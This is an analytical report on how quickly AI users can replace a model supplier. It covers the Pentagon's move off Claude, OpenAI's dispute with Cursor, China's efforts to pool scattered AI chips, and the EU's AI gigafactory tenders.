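OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, but getting its models into use took much longer. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5, 220 days after Trump's order and about five weeks after Davies's deadline, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

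Accounts conflict over when Maven, the Palantir software that the military uses to organize intelligence and select targets, stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But the BBC's sources said that Claude was part of Maven and was still in use only days before the October statement, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to describe the move as nearly finished. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, several of them anonymous. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had switched Maven's main functions while some units kept older tools built on Claude.

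The October date may not cover every use of Anthropic's models. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when Michael was asked on CNBC in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for "war activities" or supply-chain work. That answer leaves room for other uses. In April, news reports had said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong cyber abilities. The government seems to have been least willing to give up Mythos, which was the hardest model to replace.

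The replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, named them in a CBS interview and said the change had not hampered operations. Michael claimed that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. In March, one IT contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither side has published test results. By September, users may also have been comparing a new ChatGPT with a Claude that was several months old.

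### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI models from several companies. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract to supply Cursor and proposed a shutoff on November 12. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It also refused to give Cursor any future models, starting with Astra.

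OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On November 12 it extended that access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 it announced a new agreement that gives Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*). Nobody can therefore measure how quickly Cursor would have replaced OpenAI, though it is fairly clear what its users would have turned to.

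Most Cursor users already used models other than OpenAI's. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said OpenAI's models handled about 5 percent of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. He had an interest in making the loss sound small, but Cursor did offer many alternatives, including Claude and its own models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* reports that users could also install OpenAI's own coding extension, or pay OpenAI directly and connect their account to Cursor. Connecting an account would not have worked with autocomplete or with agents running in the cloud.

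Anthropic promised to keep adding compute for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Replacing a supplier that handles 5 percent of one tool's traffic takes little spare capacity. If a supplier that handled half the traffic withdrew, users could still pick another model in seconds, but the remaining suppliers might not have enough chips to serve them all.

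### Why a coding tool can switch in days

Cursor sends its users' requests over the internet to models on the suppliers' servers. To add a rival model, its engineers mainly have to send requests to a different address, adjust the instructions that go with them and check the results. They do this whenever a supplier releases an important new model, so they are well practised. The table compares this work with switching suppliers on a classified network.

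| Step | Coding tool | Classified system |
|---|---|---|
| Security approval | Customers' ordinary software checks | Vetting of the supplier and testing of each new model |
| Connection to data and tools | Already works with several suppliers | Rebuilding what engineers made for the old model |
| Testing | Run the code and see if it works | Compare answers with those of earlier models and people |
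| Retraining users | Very little, since the program stays the same | New habits for staff who had only just learned the old tool |

If the October statement is right, the whole switch took the Pentagon roughly half the time expected for security approval alone, which had looked like the longest step. In March Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Hegseth and Michael were pressing for the switch, and OpenAI, Google and xAI had all held Pentagon AI contracts since 2025. A follower that had never worked with the military might need closer to the 18 months that Anthropic's clearance took.

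Connecting the new models meant redoing work built around Claude. Maven used many prompts (written instructions to the model) and workflows that engineers had created with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A prompt that works well with one model can produce errors with another, so someone has to check and often rewrite it. In the meantime, one official said, staff were using Excel for some of the data searches that Claude had handled.

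A model is much less useful without these connections. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, already offered several leading models, but this official could not use it to build agents or connect it to an inbox. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and the tasks at home may have been easier. The official's account still suggests that a follower could win a contract and pass every security check, yet contribute little for months.

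Testing takes longer when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. A programmer can run code within seconds and go back to the old version if it fails. An analyst who asks a model to summarize thousands of intelligence reports may not notice what it left out. The Pentagon and its cloud providers therefore test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work before they approve it. They have to do this even when the supplier stays the same, because developers replace a model with a newly trained one instead of updating the old one, as they would with ordinary software.

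Retraining users should be the easiest step, since most chatbots work in similar ways. But the Pentagon's IT staff had only recently persuaded operators to use AI at all, and some resented having to start again with tools they thought were worse. Programmers who had relied on Claude Code were frustrated too.

The Pentagon had one advantage over Cursor, because it could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements, even if it missed its own deadline. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not reach or shut down the copies already running on military systems. Cursor could switch faster than the Pentagon, but it would also have needed to if OpenAI, which ran the models Cursor used, had stopped answering its requests.

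The next switch at the Pentagon should be quicker. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model and said the department now wanted several. If Maven stays compatible with all of them, replacing one could become more like choosing a different model from Cursor's menu. To switch that quickly, the Pentagon would have to test and approve new models from every supplier in advance, including suppliers it hardly uses.

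### What ordinary adoption adds

Most organizations are under no order to change anything, and they adopt AI slowly. In the Census Bureau's business survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026. At half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. The share understates how much of the economy uses AI, because most American firms are small and a corner shop counts the same as a bank. It also doesn't measure how much each firm does with AI.

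Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 percent of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The figures come from managers' own reports, and a company counted as scaling up agents may have them in only one department.

Neither survey can show how fast firms would move in a crisis, because the firms surveyed set their own pace and could wait for prices to fall or products to improve. The figures are more useful for estimating how many organizations have already done some of the work of adopting AI. A company that already runs agents has connected them to its data and trained its staff, so it may only need to change the model. The 78 percent of American firms that were not using AI in July would have to do all of that work for the first time. Until they did,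 a follower would get no revenue from them and no feedback for improving its next model.

The Pentagon's seven months are better evidence of how long a replacement would take in a crisis, since it had a deadline and was fighting a war. An organization whose staff wanted the new model might well finish sooner. But the Pentagon was an exceptionally important customer, so the suppliers had strong reason to give it their best engineers. If thousands of organizations had to replace the same supplier at once, most would have to wait for that kind of help and for chips to run the new models.

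## China's state-directed pooling of computing power

A government can also get more computing power by pooling chips that different owners already have, and China is trying to do this nationally. Its best models trail the American leaders by months, but its AI chips are scattered among internet companies, state telecom firms and computing centers built by local governments. At the end of 2025, a national platform could assign work to only about 7 percent of the capacity of these chips. Better coordination could give a Chinese developer far more compute than it has now, but the country would still be short of chips.

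### The plan and its dates

The effort began in February 2022 with East Data, West Computing, a program that moves data processing from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheaper electricity. The program has set up eight computing hubs and ten data center clusters, according to an article by the network engineer Liu Yunjie that Ginger River Review translated. A manager at China Mobile's center in Inner Mongolia told state television that power there costs about 0.33 yuan (5 cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Global Times. That is less than half the price around Beijing and Shanghai.

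The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) calls for a single national computing network. In April 2026 the leadership made it one of "six networks" of priority infrastructure, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026).

Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* cites unnamed sources on an early draft of a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology. The government hopes to connect the scattered sites by 2028 and would pay mainly with sovereign debt and state funds. The plan does not include spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

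The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) reports that in July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) for the same five years. This is twice the draft figure, perhaps because it includes private money. Spread evenly, that is $120 billion a year, about a sixth of what the largest American technology companies planned to spend in 2026. Data centers cost less to build in China, so the real difference is somewhat smaller.

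In October the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, repeated the call for a national computing network in guidelines on high-technology growth. Deutschlandfunk's *China* (2026) reports that the guidelines also cover the digital transformation of industry and preparations for AI emergencies. A more specific roadmap, which three government agencies issued in late November, calls for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips and for faster links between the hubs and areas of high demand, according to *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026).

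### What the official total means

Xinhua reports that China had 2,185 exaflops of "intelligent" computing capacity in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. One exaflop is a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) calculations a second. An H100 can do about 990 trillion a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, so the total converts as follows:

2,185 × 10<sup>18</sup> ÷ (990 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2.2 million H100-equivalents

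The table does the same for earlier dates. The June 2025 figure is calculated from the growth rate, the December figure comes from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and the March figure comes from China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).

| Date | Exaflops | H100-equivalents, if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | about 789 | 0.8 million |
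| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |

The result is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.7 to 2.8 million, but Xinhua does not give the number format behind the official total. Recent AI chips typically do twice as many 8-bit calculations as 16-bit ones. Chipmakers often double their figures again by assuming that the chip can skip zeros, whereas "dense" figures do not assume this. If many owners reported the higher numbers, the true total could be half or even a quarter as large.

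The growth, about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 12 months, is also hard to explain from the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 in all of 2026. The rest must have come from other Chinese chips, imported chips, or existing facilities that officials had not previously counted.

Most of this capacity is still outside the state's direct control. At the end of 2025 the national platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule only 110 exaflops, or about 110,000 H100-equivalents. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told a conference in July that about 70 percent of the country's computing resources were in a database that updates in real time. The often-quoted claim that the network has connected 70 percent of China's AI capacity refers only to inclusion in this database. Gao expected the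 next stage, in which selected companies share computing tasks, to take five years. Letting work move freely between providers could take another decade or two. The draft plan sets a much earlier date of 2028, although it may only require the sites to have a connection by then.

The most impressive single site is Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips in the central city of Zhengzhou. The state-backed company Sugon completed it on July 10, 2026. Li Bin, the chief designer, told Global Times that it could handle 5 to 10 percent of China's current demand for tokens if it were used only for inference. At the March rate of 140 trillion tokens a day, that would be 7 to 14 trillion a day. Work on a second cluster of the same size has begun. xAI had 100,000 chips in Memphis almost two years earlier, but Sugon built its cluster without Nvidia's chips or networking.

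### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million much more powerful chips, equivalent in computing power to 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent across Epoch's range.

The main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch worked out how many chips each source of memory could support.

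| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei has designed its chips to work around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 950PR is meant for processing the text a model receives, which depends less on memory speed than generating an answer does. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which has the same processor.

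Prices also suggest that memory is the scarce part. In September the 950DT cost more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), three times as much as the 950PR, according to Reuters reporting relayed by the Russian site CNews. Prices of Chinese AI chips had risen 20 to 50 percent in two months as HBM ran short. Epoch had assumed the 950DT would cost about $20,000, which would give it as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At $37,000 it offers about half as much.

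Sources disagree about how much HBM Chinese companies can make. Epoch estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will make enough for 240,000 chips in 2026. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei has not said who makes the memory it sells as its own. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output for the year would fall by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or a seventh. The loss would be more serious in 2027, because Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to be gone by then.

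Some analysts put more weight on SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors. American controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. As a result, SMIC's best process fits only half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation, and more of SMIC's chips are defective. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) expected output of the 950PR to fall short of demand, partly because of these problems. *China AI Chips*, by the consultancy ChoZan, puts SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, at 20 to 40 percent.

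Huawei made its processors smaller to improve the yield. If defects occur at random, the share of working chips falls exponentially with area:

yield = e<sup>−(defects per cm² × area in cm²)</sup>

The 910C used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimeters each, while the 950 uses two of about 400. If 30 percent of the larger pieces worked, then by this formula 48 percent of the smaller ones would. The smaller pieces also leave each chip with less computing power.

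Even a poor yield would probably leave Huawei with enough processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. Roughly 140 pieces of the 950's size fit on a wafer. If only a fifth of them worked, 20,000 wafers a month would still supply more than three million chips a year, about three times as many 950s as Epoch expects. SMIC has other customers, and some chips fail when joined to their memory, but these numbers support Epoch's view that memory is the tighter limit.

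Memory should become less of a problem by 2028, but Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei, down from 73 times, if Huawei relies on Chinese supplies. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte will rise from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplied together, these gaps mean Huawei would make about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China produces that year would raise this only to about 11 percent.

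Other Chinese chipmakers add to the total, but they compete for the same factories and memory. Cambricon, for example, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware doubted that it could get enough factory capacity or memory (*Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*).

### American chips, at home and abroad

China could also import chips, within limits set by both governments. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it began to consider licenses for the H200, an older Nvidia chip with the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China of half the number sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

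Few of these chips reached mainland China. Washington approved ten buyers to purchase up to 100,000 chips each, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s piled up in Hong Kong. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China.

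Chinese companies could also use American hardware by renting it in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how these countries became leading importers of AI chips once China could not buy them. On November 19 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring a license to supply advanced American chips to any data center that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, and operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

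This rule could deprive Chinese developers of more computing power than the state's program gives them. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At about $40,000 each, $44 billion would pay for 1.1 million B300s, each at least twice as fast as an H100. Some of that money would go to things other than chips, and some of the chips would have served customers outside China. But if Chinese customers lost the use of even half that number, the loss would exceed Huawei's entire output for 2026. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

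### Making scattered chips work together

Pooling is easiest for inference. A scheduler can send each request to any center that has room. That center runs a complete copy of the model on one type of chip, so the centers don't need to exchange data while the model answers. Engineers must still prepare the model for each type of chip, because programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software don't run directly on Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and other Chinese chipmakers have their own systems.

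Training is harder because the chips have to combine their results after every step. If one group of chips is twice as fast as another and engineers give both the same work, the faster group is idle half the time. If it gets two-thirds of the work instead, both finish together. Engineers can divide the training data this way, or assign more of the model's layers to the faster chips. They also have to make sure that the different chips round numbers in compatible ways and that a failure at one site doesn't stop the rest.

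Chinese software makes all this harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang conceded part of this in May, when he called for domestic hardware and software to improve from "usable" to "highly effective", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026).

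Distance is another problem. Liu, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, wants a "high-speed rail for computing power", a network that would let centers across the country work as one huge computer. Ordinary internet connections are too unreliable for this. He reports that losing 0.5 percent of data packets halves transmission efficiency, and that losing more than 1 percent reduces it almost to zero. He also cites Chinese tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart was 98 percent as efficient as training at one site. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* gives the same figure for a test network that links 40 cities and began operating in December 2025.

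The claim is plausible for some training runs. If the sites stop computing while they exchange results, their efficiency compared with a single site is:

efficiency = computing time ÷ (computing time + exchange time)

At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters produces about 200 gigabytes of results to exchange at each step. A connection of 400 gigabits per second, a speed China is introducing on its main network, would carry them in 4 seconds. If the chips compute for 200 seconds between exchanges, they are in use 98 percent of the time.

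Larger projects would do worse over the same connection. A model with a trillion parameters would need 40 seconds for each exchange, reducing efficiency to 83 percent. Efficiency would also fall to 83 percent if the smaller model were trained on ten times as many chips, because they would finish each round of computing in about 20 seconds. More connections would help, as would sending results while the chips are still working, or training methods that exchange data less often. These examples assume that every site has the same chips, so the 98 percent result may not hold for a mixture of Huawei, Cambricon and Nvidia chips.

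Liu has a professional interest in such networks, but his basic argument is sound. A country that cannot get enough chips for one giant site has good reason to join several smaller ones, even if that loses some efficiency. The network would help most where the centers have suitable chips that are mostly idle.

### Idle centers and Xi's warning

China has had underused computing centers for years. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) described a glut of AI data centers, many far from the cities where technology companies work. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* later cited an MIT Technology Review report that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was unused.

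Demand has grown enormously since then, but the problem persists. Study Times, a newspaper of the Communist Party's main training school, reported in November 2026 that equipment filled 71.4 percent of the country's data center racks at the end of June. It concluded that putting computing centers to use was harder than building them. It complained that some centers backed by local governments had bought cheap chips that could not keep up with large models, while advanced computing power remained scarce.

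The empty racks are of limited use in an emergency because China is short of chips. They offer space and perhaps electricity, which xAI struggled to get in Memphis, but SemiAnalysis notes that many older data centers can't support modern AI servers without expensive changes. The idle chips in local centers are a better reserve. They may be too weak to train a leading model, but some could run smaller models or take over routine work from better chips.

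President Xi Jinping raised the issue on October 16 during a visit to Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. The city has fewer than two million people and plans for nearly 90 data centers, according to the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Xi said he worried most about disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in and then scatters. He also criticized blind competition between places that ignored their own conditions. But he called the network an important project of the central leadership and wanted planned centers finished on schedule. His warning was therefore about waste by local governments, many already deep in debt, and not a decision to slow the national program.

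### What leading developers have received

The largest Chinese technology companies buy most of their chips, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all placed large orders with Huawei. DeepSeek has had unusually close help from Huawei, whose engineers worked with it before it released V4 in April 2026. The same Tom's Hardware article on Huawei's revenue reports that DeepSeek runs V4 on Ascend chips in its own systems, and that Alibaba's and Tencent's clouds offered the model within hours of its release. DeepSeek can therefore reach many users without owning much hardware.

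No public record shows the state assigning a large part of the national network to DeepSeek or any other leading developer. The leaked figure of about 20,000 Nvidia-class chips suggests that DeepSeek had received little by mid-2026. Six months earlier, the national platform could schedule 110 exaflops, more than five times what those chips would provide. Officials described that capacity as serving the economy, scientific research and government, so DeepSeek would have had to compete with many other users for it.

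Some developers may also have relied on American chips that they were not allowed to buy. American officials have claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. A study described by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in several Chinese models' published weights that also suggest the use of banned chips. If this evidence is right, China's best models depend partly on chips that their owners have good reason to leave off any official list.

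### What Beijing could do in an emergency

Chinese law gives the state more power over existing chips than Washington has under the Defense Production Act. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the standing committee of China's legislature to order full or partial mobilization. If a direct threat requires immediate action, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can take necessary measures first and then report to the committee. The state can then requisition civilian facilities and equipment, and the owners must comply. It must return the property when it no longer needs it and pay for losses. The law also makes most adults liable for defense duties, which could include running a data center.

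The state would not always need this law. It controls the big telecom companies, sets the terms on which data centers get land and power, and can refuse imports. Its handling of the H200s shows that it can keep chips from companies that badly want them. Giving chips to a chosen developer should be easier, at least where a state firm owns them.

How much this would help depends on how many chips the state could redirect. If it gave one developer a fifth of the official total, or about 440,000 H100-equivalents, that would be 22 times DeepSeek's reported fleet, enough to train larger models and serve far more users. But it would be only a quarter of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The entire official total is little more than a third of what the five best-supplied American developers used then, and they have added a great deal since.

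A developer could quickly take over large sites with chips that its model already runs on. Anthropic expected to take over Colossus 1 within a month, and DeepSeek might do the same with a large Ascend cluster. Sites with other chips would take longer, and small or outdated centers might never be worth the effort. Any transfer would also take computing power away from companies, hospitals and some of the 600 million Chinese who use generative AI.

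An order to mobilize would not produce more memory. New HBM factories take years to build, so in the first months of a crisis China would have to rely on the chips it already had, plus whatever it could import. The H200s in Hong Kong would be the largest quick addition. If all 600,000 were still there, they would increase the official total by more than a quarter. Beijing could let them in by changing its policy, but Washington or Nvidia might have moved them elsewhere by then.

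## Plans to pool compute among middle powers and firms

China's government can order the companies under its control to share their chips, while European governments first have to negotiate with each other and with private investors. Those negotiations have been going on in the European Union since February 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a plan for "AI gigafactories". Companies would build and run these large data centers, and the EU and national governments would buy computing time in them. By early December 2026 the EU had not chosen a site or signed a contract.

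### Money and dates

The European Commission wants up to seven AI gigafactories. It expects up to €10 billion from public budgets and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The competition has separate tracks for medium and large sites. The table gives the terms for each track from the *Tender Specifications* (2026) of EuroHPC JU, the joint supercomputing body of the EU and participating states.

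| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Power for computing equipment, full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |

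National governments have to at least match the EU's money. The first phase, a fifth of the public total, therefore comes to €1 billion from the EU and €1 billion from member states. The rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed. e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that the Commission originally planned €20 billion in support.

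Governments will use this money to buy computing time for five years after a site opens, not to fund construction directly. Each consortium must therefore finance the whole project itself, using the public contract to reassure its lenders. The tender estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion.

The schedule has slipped repeatedly. The Commission hoped to select the winners by the end of 2025, but the formal competition did not open until July 30, 2026, with bids due on November 12. In October the organizers moved that deadline to December 3 because nobody had submitted a bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In November they gave bidders for medium sites until February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish their national budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial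 Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At the end of November they extended the deadline for large sites to December 30.

The Commission still plans to choose winners in early 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Each winner must open its first phase within 18 months of signing its contract. If the contracts are signed by spring 2027, the first phases should open by autumn 2028. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, was more cautious in November. She called the delay "very regrettable" and hoped projects could start within a year (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)), which would allow openings as late as spring 2029.

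American companies have built much more in less time. xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in the month von der Leyen announced the gigafactories, and had more than a million H100-equivalents there 16 months later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a similar comparison with OpenAI's site in Abilene, which received its first chips in June 2025, as the Commission was collecting 76 expressions of interest. By December, the site was running an estimated 100,000 GB200s.

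### What Europe has now and what the sites would add

Europe's most powerful public machine for AI is JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 H100-equivalents. EuroHPC JU has deployed 12 supercomputers in all (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). It is also setting up 19 "AI factories", smaller centers that give start-ups and researchers computing time and advice. Virkkunen said in November that some were running and others were under construction (Diário de Notícias, *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*).

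In 2025 the EU had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute, while the United States had about 75 percent. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appeared to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses. Chips in smaller or unreported European data centers would narrow that gap somewhat.

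If every winner builds only the minimum, the seven gigafactories will start with 220,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than xAI's Colossus 1 has. At full size they would have 600,000, just over half of what xAI's Colossus 2 had in June 2026. They could well be larger, because the tender sets no upper limit. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of compute, €30 billion would pay for roughly a million H100-equivalents, but that is still less than Colossus 2 already had, and it would arrive several years later.

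These fleets are nevertheless large enough to train a serious model. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define an AI middle power partly by its lack of a frontier developer. They use the threshold in a Californian law, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By published estimates, neither Mistral nor Canada's Cohere has reached it. If chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, the time needed is:

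training time = operations ÷ (chips × 990 × 10<sup>12</sup> per second × 0.4)

A gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass the threshold in about 29 days, and JUPITER would take about four months. Europe could therefore already have trained a model of that size if governments had given one developer all of JUPITER, though the developer would also have needed compute for earlier experiments.

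### Why bidders hesitate

The Commission expected four or five proposals when it asked for expressions of interest, but by its own count it received 77, for 60 locations. Enthusiasm has since faded. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, relaying another outlet's interviews with participants, reports that their main worry is demand, because very few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. They also dislike depending on public money that nobody has approved. The advertised 34 percent public contribution covers only computing equipment, so the public share of the total cost of building and running a site will be much lower.

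One of their complaints seems to rest on a misunderstanding. They say the rules require an even split between training models and running them, when customers mostly want to run them. But the tender's even split for medium sites is between development platforms and ready-made AI services. It applies only to the computing time that governments buy, and governments can adjust it later.

Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have pulled out of a bid led by the German builder Hochtief, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*, which cites the newspaper *Handelsblatt*. Spain's consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. The Czech bidder, České Radiokomunikace, has already started building near Prague and intends to open its data center even if it loses, so a public contract there may pay for capacity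 that Europe would have had anyway.

The tender also lets American cloud companies become major customers and operate their share largely as they wish, although the site must still screen the end users. This would help solve the problem of demand. But if governments suddenly wanted the whole site for one large training run, much of it would already be promised to others. The operator only has to make its best efforts to give governments a large undivided block of chips for such a run.

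### Proposals for a joint frontier project

The gigafactories would pool money and computing time, but each user would still develop its own models. Some proposals would have several countries train a single frontier model together.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, expand gradually, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually reach agreements with adversaries. Countries would join to get access to advanced chips, and training would take place at heavily guarded sites. Belfield argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to large technology companies or individual states. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

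The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. The project would begin with European states and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The think tank estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, about as much as the gigafactory program, but the money would go to one institution instead of seven businesses.

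Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Members would combine their land, electricity, capital and supply chains, approve each other's investments faster and do joint research on AI safety, none of which requires a shared model. They also advise governments against spending scarce public money on data centers, because faster permits and grid connections would do more to attract private investment.

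| Proposal | Who contributes | Who would probably hold the weights | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, allies and companies | The partnership, at guarded sites | Join the leader and share control |
| CERN for AI | European states and close partners | The joint institution | Build an independent alternative |
| Carnegie coalition | The United States and other democracies | Each company, as now | Join the leader against China |

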